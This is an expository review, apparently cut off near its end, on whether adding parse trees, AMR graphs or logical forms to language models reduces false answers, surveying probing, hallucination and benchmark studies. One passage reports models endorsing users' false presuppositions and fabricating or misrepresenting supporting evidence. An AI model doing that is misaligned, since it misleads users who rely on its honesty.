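# Does explicit grammatical and semantic structure make language models more truthful?

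## What linguistic structure and truthfulness mean for a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn mostly from plain strings of words. Sentences also have structure. Words group into phrases, each verb has its own subject, and the whole sentence describes an event and its participants. Linguists have several notations for this structure, and researchers have tried giving them to language models in the hope that models that process sentence structure better will make fewer errors. But a method can reduce grammatical errors without reducing false statements, or vice versa.

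Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and at each position gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the sum

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. The contribution of a single token to this sum is its surprisal, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The product of pretraining is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic graders score highly. Everything after pretraining goes by the name of post-training. Prompting leaves the parameters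 alone: the user simply puts instructions, examples or extra information into the input. Explicit structure can enter at any of these points, and the cost falls steeply from pretraining to prompting.

The sum above has no term for subjects, clauses or facts. After the words "The reporter that the senator attacked", a verb is likely to come next, because "reporter" still lacks one. Keeping track of clauses therefore helps a model lower the sum, but only by improving its prediction of the next token. Truth also affects the sum only indirectly, because a model lowers it by predicting what people wrote, whether true or false.

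### One sentence in five notations

"The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error" is a useful test sentence because the noun closest before "admitted" is the wrong one. The senator did the attacking and the reporter did the admitting. A constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases, looks like this when written with brackets:

```
(S (NP (NP The reporter)
       (SBAR (WHNP that)
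             (S (NP the senator)
                (VP attacked))))
   (VP admitted
       (NP the error)))
```

S marks a clause, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase, SBAR a subordinate clause, and WHNP the relative pronoun that introduces it. The brackets put "that the senator attacked" inside the subject of "admitted" and preserve the word order, but they do not mark the reporter as the person attacked. Fuller trees add a silent element after "attacked" and link it to "that", but Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, removed those elements before training their models. A model "trained on parse trees" can therefore get less information than a linguist would expect.

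A dependency tree has no phrases. It links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, starting here from "admitted":

```
admitted --nsubj-----> reporter
reporter --det-------> The
reporter --acl:relcl-> attacked
attacked --obj-------> that
attacked --nsubj-----> senator
senator  --det-------> the
admitted --obj-------> error
error    --det-------> the
```

The labels nsubj, obj and det stand for subject, object and determiner. Universal Dependencies is an annotation scheme shared across many languages. Under its *acl:relcl* guideline, a link runs from a noun to the main word of its relative clause, here from "reporter" to "attacked". Subjects and objects are now explicit, but the victim of the attack is identified only indirectly. The object of "attacked" is "that", and the reader has to know that "that" stands for the reporter.

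Abstract Meaning Representation takes that step. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, designed AMR so that sentences with the same basic meaning would receive the same graph. Linearised, meaning written out as a string, the graph for the example is roughly:

```
(a / admit-01
   :arg0 (p / person
            :arg0-of (r / report-01)
            :arg1-of (t / attack-01
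                        :arg0 (s / senator)))
   :arg1 (e / error))
```

Each letter before a slash is a variable, and each word after it is a concept. The numbers identify verb senses in a catalogue called PropBank. For these verbs, :arg0 is the doer and :arg1 is the thing acted on, while "-of" reverses a relation. The graph represents the reporter as a person who reports and whom the senator attacked. AMR omits articles, tense and number. It has no universal quantifier, so it treats "all" as a modifier. It also doesn't distinguish real events from hypothetical ones, so in the graph for "The boy wants to go", the wanting and the going have equal status. This is a problem for judging truth, which often depends on whether an event happened.

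Triples, the format of many fact databases, cut the sentence into separate records:

```
(senator, attacked, reporter)
(reporter, admitted, error)
```

These records are easy to store and look up, but they no longer show that the attack identifies which reporter is meant. Unless the database gives each entity its own identifier, nothing guarantees that both records concern the same reporter. Dates and sources need extra fields.

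A logical formula can hold on to more:

∃s ∃r ∃e [Senator(s) ∧ Reporter(r) ∧ Error(e) ∧ Attacked(s, r) ∧ Admitted(r, e) ∧ ∀x ((Reporter(x) ∧ Attacked(s, x)) → x = r)]

The formula means that there is a senator, a reporter and an error, that the senator attacked the reporter, that the reporter admitted the error, and that the senator attacked no other reporter. The last clause expresses part of the meaning of "the", and it needs the universal quantifier, which AMR lacks. A program can derive consequences from the formula, for instance that somebody admitted an error. The formula doesn't preserve the sentence's wording or its past tense, though a longer formula could include the tense.

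If we swap the two nouns, so that the senator admits the error, all five notations fit the new sentence just as well. They distinguish the two readings but contain no information about which event took place.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

A language model is truthful if it asserts nothing false, while its factual accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is accurate and "Sydney" is false. "I don't know" is truthful but doesn't count as a correct answer. Truthfulness also differs from faithfulness to a source. If a document names Sydney as the capital, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the document but still false.

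A model can be consistent without being truthful. It might state that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the federal parliament sits in Sydney and that Canberra is not the capital. All three statements are false, but they don't contradict each other. Linguistic competence is also distinct from truthfulness. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is grammatical but false, while "Canberra are the capital of Australia" names the right city despite its grammatical error.

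The word "hallucination" covers several of these failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the common division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In its example of an intrinsic hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained the evidence for the correct answer, 1.

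*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a language model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates and covering 12 kinds of grammatical phenomenon. In a typical pair, "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical and "The cats annoys Tim" is not. The model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token. Guessing yields 50%. GPT-2, the best model tested, reached 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges.

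BLiMP's design also prevents a sentence's truth from affecting the score. The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are then equally odd, so knowledge of the world cannot help a model choose between them. A higher BLiMP score is therefore no evidence that a model is more truthful. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the benchmark for its implausible sentences and low structural variety, which limit what it can show even about grammar.

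The usual test of truthfulness is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions in 38 categories. Some people would answer these questions falsely because of a misconception, for example when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. *TruthfulQA* counts "No comment" as a true answer, so a model could get a perfect truth score by declining every question. It therefore also measures whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. The best model of 2021, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human participant scored 94% and 87%.

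Later studies often report truth times informativeness instead. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the benchmark's main metric and computes it by multiplying the two scores. A model that always refuses to answer then scores 100% × 0% = 0%. The product can differ from the share of answers that are both true and informative. If each score is 60%, the product is 36%, but the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Many TruthfulQA comparisons have statistical weaknesses, and comparing two papers also requires checking which of these figures each one reports.

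### Four causes of a false answer

A model may answer falsely because it misread the question, never learned the fact, learned the fact but did not retrieve it, or repeated a falsehood that people commonly write. Explicit structure is much more relevant to some of these causes than to others.

Explicit linguistic structure is naturally suited to correcting misreadings. If a model takes the senator to be the one who admitted the error, when it was the reporter, a parse that makes "reporter" the subject of "admitted" supplies the missing information. There is some evidence that models misread sentences in this way, but how often they do is an empirical question.

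Where the model never learned the fact, parsing the question cannot supply it. Kalai and colleagues show why such gaps turn into false statements. They treat the base model as a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors, according to whether it gives them a probability above a threshold. They then prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the ratio is tiny and the classification error for unseen birthdays is large. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even when the training text contains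 no errors. Post-training often fails to fix the problem, they argue, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points and a lucky guess one. Triples could help here if they brought in facts that the text lacked, but then the new facts would deserve the credit, and plain sentences might have delivered them equally well.

Retrieval failures are common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in the order of the source text and two reversed. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Reversed questions were harder. GPT-5 recalled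 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When given multiple-choice options, models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better, so they had encoded the association.

Training text that states a fact in both directions might make the fact easier to retrieve. Rewording the question looks less promising, since Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source wording with natural rephrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. In models built to reason before answering, that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly. So if a study adds structure that also gives the model more tokens to compute with, the extra tokens could explain any improvement.

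Falsehoods that models imitate from their training text are the hardest case for structure, because a false sentence such as "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck" can be grammatical and have an ordinary logical form. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also tested whether odd syntax caused the errors. Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores. When the researchers edited one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better, as they usually do. Most errors on this benchmark therefore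 do not seem to come from grammatical form, although Lin and colleagues concede that more semantic weaknesses are harder to rule out.

### The case for adding structure, and the case that models already have it

The hopeful position had good experimental support in 2019, when researchers from MIT, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and other institutions published two studies of grammar-trained models. Wilcox and colleagues trained three models on the same news text, about 950,000 tokens. The first was an LSTM, then the standard kind of text-only network. The second was a recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which builds a constituency tree as it predicts words. At each step it opens a phrase, adds a word, or closes a phrase and compresses it into a single unit. Compression puts "reporter" and "admitted" next to each other in the model's working state, however long the clause between them is.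 The third model predicted the same tree-building steps but did not compress phrases.

The tests used surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is under the model. "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise" is grammatical, but "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" lacks an object, and a model that has learned the rule should assign higher surprisal to the gap in the second sentence. The RNNG showed a significantly stronger effect than the LSTM in 8 of 13 grammatical configurations of this kind. The two tree-trained models were also significantly better than the LSTM at predicting where "ever" may appear, with 85% and 88% accuracy. No model beat chance with "any". All three models were trained on the same text, so these results are solid evidence that trees help a model learn grammar from little data.

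The MIT News announcement, *Teaching language models grammar really does make them smarter*, made a broader claim. Peng Qian, a co-author of both studies, told MIT News that getting the structure right matters for understanding a sentence's meaning. That is surely correct, and it leads to the hope that models with better structure will understand more and therefore give fewer wrong answers. The experiments tested grammar but not truthfulness.

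A more radical proposal would filter the training text itself by logical form. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, in which a proposition has sense only if it pictures a possible state of affairs. On this view, models hallucinate because they predict tokens without any check on whether their sentences picture anything. Developers of systems for technical, scientific or safety-critical decisions would therefore remove or flag sentences that fail the test, including ethical, aesthetic and religious claims, and leave looser uses of language to systems for art or emotional support. The appeal is that such a system's statements would at least be checkable.

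The proposed filter would not remove false statements. On Wittgenstein's account, a false proposition still has sense because it pictures a state of affairs that happens not to exist. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would therefore pass the filter, as would any statement that gives someone the wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues' result also implies that a base model trained only on true, well-formed statements would still produce false ones about facts that rarely appeared in its training data.

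The opposing position is that large models learn linguistic structure from text unaided. An early form of it appears in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019), which compared an RNNG and a small LSTM, each trained on about a million tokens, with LSTMs trained on about 90 million and 800 million tokens of plain text. The small LSTM tracked clause structure weakly or not at all. The large LSTMs tracked it comparably to the RNNG, though not on every test. Only the large LSTMs were sensitive to whether a verb can take an object, a cue the RNNG missed despite its syntax trees. Training on more text had made up for much of the lack of annotation, and today's models are trained on vastly more text than any of these.

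Richard Futrell, who worked on both 2019 studies, now defends the general claim. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject the inference that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. They point out that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people represent only sound. They also cite experiments that locate hierarchical structure inside models and then alter it to see whether the output changes. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) likewise credits prediction alone with teaching models to use language, and treats their failure to draw a syntactician's tree on request as irrelevant. Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) tested AMR more directly in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*. They probed two models of about 8 billion parameters and found that AMR graphs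 gave them no relational information they could not already extract from the plain sentence.

Given this evidence, anyone who proposes adding parses to a large model now has to show that the model lacked the information they contain. The evidence does not settle the question, because a model that represents structure can still sometimes get it wrong. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the parses latent in these models "can be wrong".

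## Checking whether false answers come from misread sentences

A model can answer falsely because its latent parse of a sentence is wrong, or because the parse is right but has no effect on the answer. Explicit structure might help in either case, but it won't help much if most false answers have other causes, so a developer should find out how common misreading is before adding it. Researchers have mostly studied this question indirectly, by looking for syntax in models' internal states, changing the wording of prompts, or searching large collections of answers for patterns.

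### Recovering a parse from a model's internal states

Each layer of a language model represents every word in a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether one can recover the sentence's dependency tree from those vectors. *Derivational Probing* (2025) explains that the method relies on tree distance, the number of links on the path between two words. In "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", "reporter" and "admitted" are five words apart but only one link apart in the tree. "Senator" and "admitted" are only two words apart but three links apart.

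The probe is a matrix B. Training adjusts B and leaves the language model alone, so that the quantity

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

comes as close as possible to the tree distance between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their vectors. An algorithm then joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and researchers count how many of its links match a reference parse. Since B can only apply a linear transformation, a good match suggests that the vectors already contained the tree in a fairly simple form.

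Sentence structure can usually be recovered from a language model's internal representations. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover syntax from 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 parsed sentences for each model. Syntax was typically easiest to recover from the middle layers. Even in a model where most layers yielded poor trees, the best layer yielded more than 70% of the correct links between words. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of 147 probing studies, finds that they detect syntactic information at comparable rates across grammatical phenomena, but with varying accuracy. In the review's regression on 1,577 results, agreement is associated with about 11 percentage points higher accuracy, while negation and argument structure (which participants a verb takes) are each associated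 with about 9 points lower accuracy. Errors in negation or argument structure are more likely than agreement errors to change what a sentence claims.

The standard probe's links also have no labels or direction, so "The reporter that attacked the senator admitted the error" has exactly the same links as the original sentence, even though the attacker and the victim have changed places. A model could therefore get a perfect probe score and still have the roles backwards. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also examines the polar probe, which predicts the type and direction of each link and so could in principle distinguish the two sentences.

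### Encoded structure may go unused

Even if the probe finds the right tree, the model may not use that tree to produce its answer. If probes measured the syntax that models rely on, models with better probe scores should do better on BLiMP, the test of grammatical sentence pairs. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant relationship between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy across their 32 models for any of three syntactic probes. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and scores from a probe that predicts which word each word depends on accounted for none.

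The researchers then looked at individual sentences. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs to link the verb to its subject, so it should succeed where the probe finds that link. But in three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success matched the model's only about 40–60% of the time for most models. Probe scores correlated with results on only one grammatical phenomenon, agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and their antecedents. This correlation is weak evidence because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning also predicted results on one BLiMP phenomenon, irregular word forms.

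These results don't show that models ignore syntax. The 32 models have similar BLiMP scores, so the probes have little variation to predict, and Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any internal states. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) contrasts probing with causal analysis. Futrell and Mahowald cite causal experiments in which altering hierarchical structure does affect the output. The safer conclusion is that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that a model read a particular sentence correctly. The same caution applies to Nguyen and colleagues' probe of AMR, since a model that can extract a relation from a sentence might not use it when answering.

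The gap between the structure a model encodes and the structure it uses can support the case for explicit structure. *Gated Tree Cross-attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) argues that "encoding is not usage" and treats the gap as a reason to give models trees in a form they can use. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that large models already have the information, but supporters still need evidence that failing to use it causes false answers.

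### Knowing the language and knowing the facts

Better syntax might improve factual answers indirectly if both relied on the same ability. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to accomplish goals in the world. Formal competence includes word formation, syntax and word meanings. Functional competence includes logical and social reasoning, world knowledge, and keeping track of the situation a text describes. They argue that a network of areas in the human brain supports language processing but not logical or social reasoning.

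Under this division, working out who attacked whom from the grammar is a formal ability, and knowing the capital of Australia is a functional one. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their time to be surprisingly good at formal abilities but uneven at functional ones. That judgment no longer describes current models, but the distinction is still useful.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether the division exists inside five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared circuits, which are small sets of internal connections that are enough to perform a task. To find the circuit for subject-verb agreement, for example, they used pairs of inputs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They ran the model on the plural version but gave every connection outside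 the proposed circuit its values from the singular version. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was enough to produce the correct agreement. For each of ten tasks, they kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

The results were mixed. The circuits for different grammatical tasks shared few connections, which is evidence against a single grammar module. The median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division between formal and functional tasks when they used one task's circuit to perform another. The median share of performance recovered was 11% between formal tasks and 14% between functional tasks, but only 1% or 5% between a formal and a functional task, depending on which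 task's circuit was used.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar separation during a model's pretraining. The grammatical acceptability of the model's text changed sharply between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens, but its results on tests of school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching change.

A model that gets better at agreement or word order therefore won't necessarily recall facts better. But answering a complicated question takes both abilities, so a failure in grammar can still lead to a false answer. The circuit experiments provide little evidence about sentences that are hard to read, because they used short prompts, usually with one-word answers, and required the models to be good at every task.

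### When a sentence pattern replaces its meaning

Syntax can also cause errors more directly. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that has seen one kind of fact expressed in one kind of sentence will respond to the sentence pattern instead of the words. The paper defines a pattern, or syntactic template, as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

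For the main experiment, the researchers built a dataset in which they controlled this association. They took triples from a database derived from Wikipedia, covering 17 relations in four domains: locations, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own template and kept the wording neutral, so that the template rather than the words revealed the domain. A country fact, for example, might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The training set contained 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on it, then asked them to supply the missing second entity.

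The researchers tested five variants of each prompt to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the template. The exact variant kept the training wording. The synonym variant replaced key words but kept the template and meaning. The antonym variant kept the template but reversed the meaning, and the disfluent variant filled the template with random words of the right parts of speech. The paraphrase kept the meaning but used a different template. Each variant also had a cross-domain version, which put entities from one kind of fact into a template for another. The table gives the share of correct completions for the 7-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning. Its examples use the researchers' simpler illustration, a question about Paris.

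| Variant | Illustration | In domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Putting the same entities into another domain's template reduced accuracy from 0.92 to 0.51, although the neutral sentences meant much the same thing. Reversing the meaning within the familiar template left accuracy at 0.90. A model that attended to meaning should have shown nearly the opposite pattern. Memorisation of entity pairs doesn't explain the results either, because a model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would have done well in every template. The low scores on disfluent sentences show that the model needed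 a fairly coherent sentence as well as the familiar template.

Using a larger model did not prevent the drop in accuracy across domains. With 13 billion parameters, accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.94 in domain to 0.40 across domains. In-domain accuracy on paraphrases rose with model size, from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the largest, but the largest model's accuracy on paraphrases still fell to 0.50 across domains.

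The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach this shortcut, but the conditions were unusually favourable to it. Because the wording was neutral, the template was one of the few clues to which fact the model should give, so relying on it helped during training. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on ordinary instruction data. In tweet sentiment classification with some words replaced by synonyms, changing the template from in-domain to cross-domain lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 0.85 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.69 to 0.36.

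These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers did not know which templates the models had seen with which data. Instead, they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. This method produces some of the drop by itself, since a model that answers wrongly with one wording will often answer wrongly with a close variant. The researchers could confirm only for OLMo-2 that the training data had included the task, and they tested no reasoning models.

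Still, the main experiment suggests that regular, carefully structured sentences can mislead a model they are meant to improve. A developer who turns a database of triples into training text with one template per relation recreates the conditions under which OLMo-2 learned to neglect meaning. Shaib and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for associations between sentence patterns and domains, and varying the syntax of the training data within each domain. If country facts occur in many sentence patterns, and those patterns also occur with other kinds of fact, the pattern no longer predicts the domain. This remedy is plausible, though their experiments establish the problem and don't establish how much the remedy would help.

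### Which questions tend to get false answers

A different approach is to collect many questions and see whether the grammatically difficult ones get worse answers. Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, using 2,500 news tweets as prompts for 15 models. More formal and more concrete prompts tended to produce fewer hallucinations, but the results for readability were inconclusive.

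In a much larger study, *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets, all answered by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A language model labelled each query for 17 features, such as negation or lack of specificity, and they added numerical measures such as the number of clauses. To reduce the influence of memorised benchmark questions, they generated six paraphrases of every query and scored the answers to those. The score combined a language model's rating of correctness with two measures of textual similarity. A query was "safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

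They then fitted an ordinal model, a regression for categories that have an order but no fixed spacing:

log [Pr(Y ≤ k) / Pr(Y > k)] = τₖ − η.

Y is 0 for safe, 1 for borderline and 2 for risky. The two cutpoints τ₀ and τ₁ separate the categories, and η is the sum of the contributions of the query's features. Exponentiating a feature's coefficient gives its odds ratio, which is how much the feature's presence multiplies the odds of a riskier category when the other features stay the same.

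| Feature | How measured | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | judged by a language model | 2.38 |
| Clause complexity | judged by a language model | 1.76 |
| Negation | judged by a language model | 1.36 |
| Presupposition | judged by a language model | 1.06 |
| Dependency depth | calculated | 0.88 |
| Number of clauses | calculated | 0.77 |
| Answerability | judged by a language model | 0.33 |

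An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an outcome rather than its probability. If a query has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 2.38 raises the chance to about 37%, and the ratio for clause complexity raises it to about 31%. The ratio for answerability, meaning that the query has a clear and retrievable answer, lowers it to about 8%. The largest associations are therefore with whether a question is specific and answerable, and parsing a vague or unanswerable question does not make it specific or answerable.

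Queries that the language model judged to have complex clauses were riskier, but queries that a parser found to have more clauses or deeper dependency trees were safer. The sizes of these associations are not directly comparable, because the judgement is a yes-or-no label and the parser-based measures use rescaled units. The simple correlations with risk also differ in sign, at 0.16 for judged complexity, −0.27 for the number of clauses and −0.20 for dependency depth. If nested syntax itself were the main cause of the risk, the parser-based measures should have the same sign as the judgement.

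One possible explanation is that the judging model labelled queries complex when they were confusing for other reasons. Watson and colleagues suggest that additional structure can provide helpful context. Task format may also contribute, since the published odds ratios come from the version of the regression that does not adjust for dataset or format. Longer queries had lower risk in the pooled results (odds ratio 0.81), but among open-ended questions the risk rose with length. The number of clauses is closely correlated with length, so it might show the same pattern.

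Watson and colleagues stress that their study is observational and covers one class of models. They found enough otherwise comparable queries with and without each feature to support a rough adjusted comparison for specificity and clause complexity, and they consider these two features the best candidates for simplification. But the risk score complicates any claim about grammar, because it comes from six rewordings whose clause structure may differ from the original's. If the answers remain wrong across all six, the difficulty may lie in the question's content.

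### Negation and false presuppositions

Negation is a more promising place to look for misreading, because one word can reverse the truth of a sentence. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took statements labelled as true or hallucinated in existing datasets and used GPT-4o to insert one "not" into each, so that the correct label changed. They filtered the results automatically, then inspected all 1,950 remaining examples by hand. They then asked small open models whether the original and negated statements were hallucinations.

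Performance fell in 17 of 18 comparisons across three models. Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 77% to 55% on answers to questions and from 78% to 45% on dialogue, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the problem was a bias towards calling negated statements hallucinations, so some errors may not be failures to understand "not". The test also measured how well models recognise false statements rather than how often they produce them, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The result agrees with the lower probe accuracy on negation, but it does not show how often a current frontier model gives a false answer because it missed a "not". In Watson and colleagues' much larger sample, negation had an odds ratio of 1.36 but a correlation with risk of only 0.03.

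A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "When did the senator apologise for attacking the reporter?" presupposes both an attack and an apology. If there was no apology, any date is a false answer, and a truthful model should correct the question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models make such corrections in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. They compared models from December 2025 with reasoning on and off, or set higher and lower.

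Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average with reasoning, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this measure, challenged 74% of the false claims with reasoning and 69% without.

Most of these errors do not look like grammatical misreadings. The claim stayed the same at every level, while how strongly the user seemed to believe it or want support for it varied. In 240 responses that endorsed false claims, models selectively presented or misrepresented evidence in 43% of cases and fabricated it in about 12%. A model must interpret a claim reasonably well to assemble evidence for it. A parse could make the presupposition easier to isolate, but the model would still have to identify it as false and contradict the user.

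The usual remedy is to have a model list a question's presuppositions and check each one. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) notes that false presuppositions are far more common in many benchmarks than in real questions. Most real questions presuppose only true things, and the paper finds that weak checking worsens performance on general questions. A checker that rejects a true presupposition turns a good answer into a bad one. Any method that intervenes on every question carries this risk, including one that adds a parse.

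### How much could repairing misreadings gain?

A simple formula combines these considerations. Assume that the model always answers, so that every answer is either right or wrong. Then

gain = e·m·r − (1 − e)·h,

where e is the error rate, m the share of errors due to misreading, r the share of those that the method repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The first product is the number of answers repaired per question asked, and the second is the number spoiled.

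In this example, a model answers 40% of questions wrongly, and misreading causes a tenth of those errors. The method corrects half of the misreading errors but makes 2% of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.020 − 0.012 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. The inputs here and in the other rows below are illustrative.

| Case | e | m | r | h | Gain in points |
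|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | +0.8 |
| Perfect repair, nothing spoiled | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Misreading three times as common | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.02 | +4.8 |
| More accurate model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −1.3 |

Repairing misreadings alone can gain at most e·m. In the starting case this limit is 4 points, and the method gains only a fifth of that because it spoils more than half as many answers as it repairs. If it spoiled 3.3% of right answers, it would gain nothing. A more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil, so a method that helped an older model could harm a newer one. A test made up entirely of hard sentences can be misleading because it raises m far above its value in ordinary use. If the test includes only questions the model got wrong, it also cannot measure h.

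A developer can estimate m from a sample of the model's own wrong answers. For each one, the developer asks the model who did what in the question, then asks for the same fact in a short, plain sentence. If the model gets the roles wrong in the original but answers the plain version correctly, misreading is the likely cause. If it answers both versions incorrectly, it probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. Some answers change by chance between runs, so the developer should also repeat the original question unchanged and count how many errors disappear. To estimate h, the developer applies the proposed method to a sample of questions that the model already answers correctly.

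The sample doesn't have to be huge, but a few dozen errors are too few. If 20 of 200 wrong answers are misreadings, the 95% confidence interval for m is roughly 7% to 15%. With an error rate of 40%, the ceiling is then between about 2.6 and 6 percentage points.

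## Rewriting the question or adding a parse to the prompt

A developer who finds that misreading causes enough false answers to be worth fixing can try two methods without retraining the model. One uses a parser to rewrite the question in simpler English, so the model receives only ordinary sentences. The other keeps the original question and adds its parse to the prompt. Both require few resources, but there is little evidence on whether they make answers more truthful. Researchers have tested parser-based rewriting on TruthfulQA, but most studies of parses in prompts measure other outcomes, such as translation quality.

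### Rewriting a question through its meaning graph

Fan, Li and Gao (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models by Preprocessing Questions into Child-Comprehensible*, start from an analogy with young children, who understand short subject-verb-object sentences before they can handle embedded clauses. One of their examples of a sentence that children misread is "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error". A child may think that the reporter was the attacker. To spare language models the same difficulty, they built a program that processes each question in four steps:

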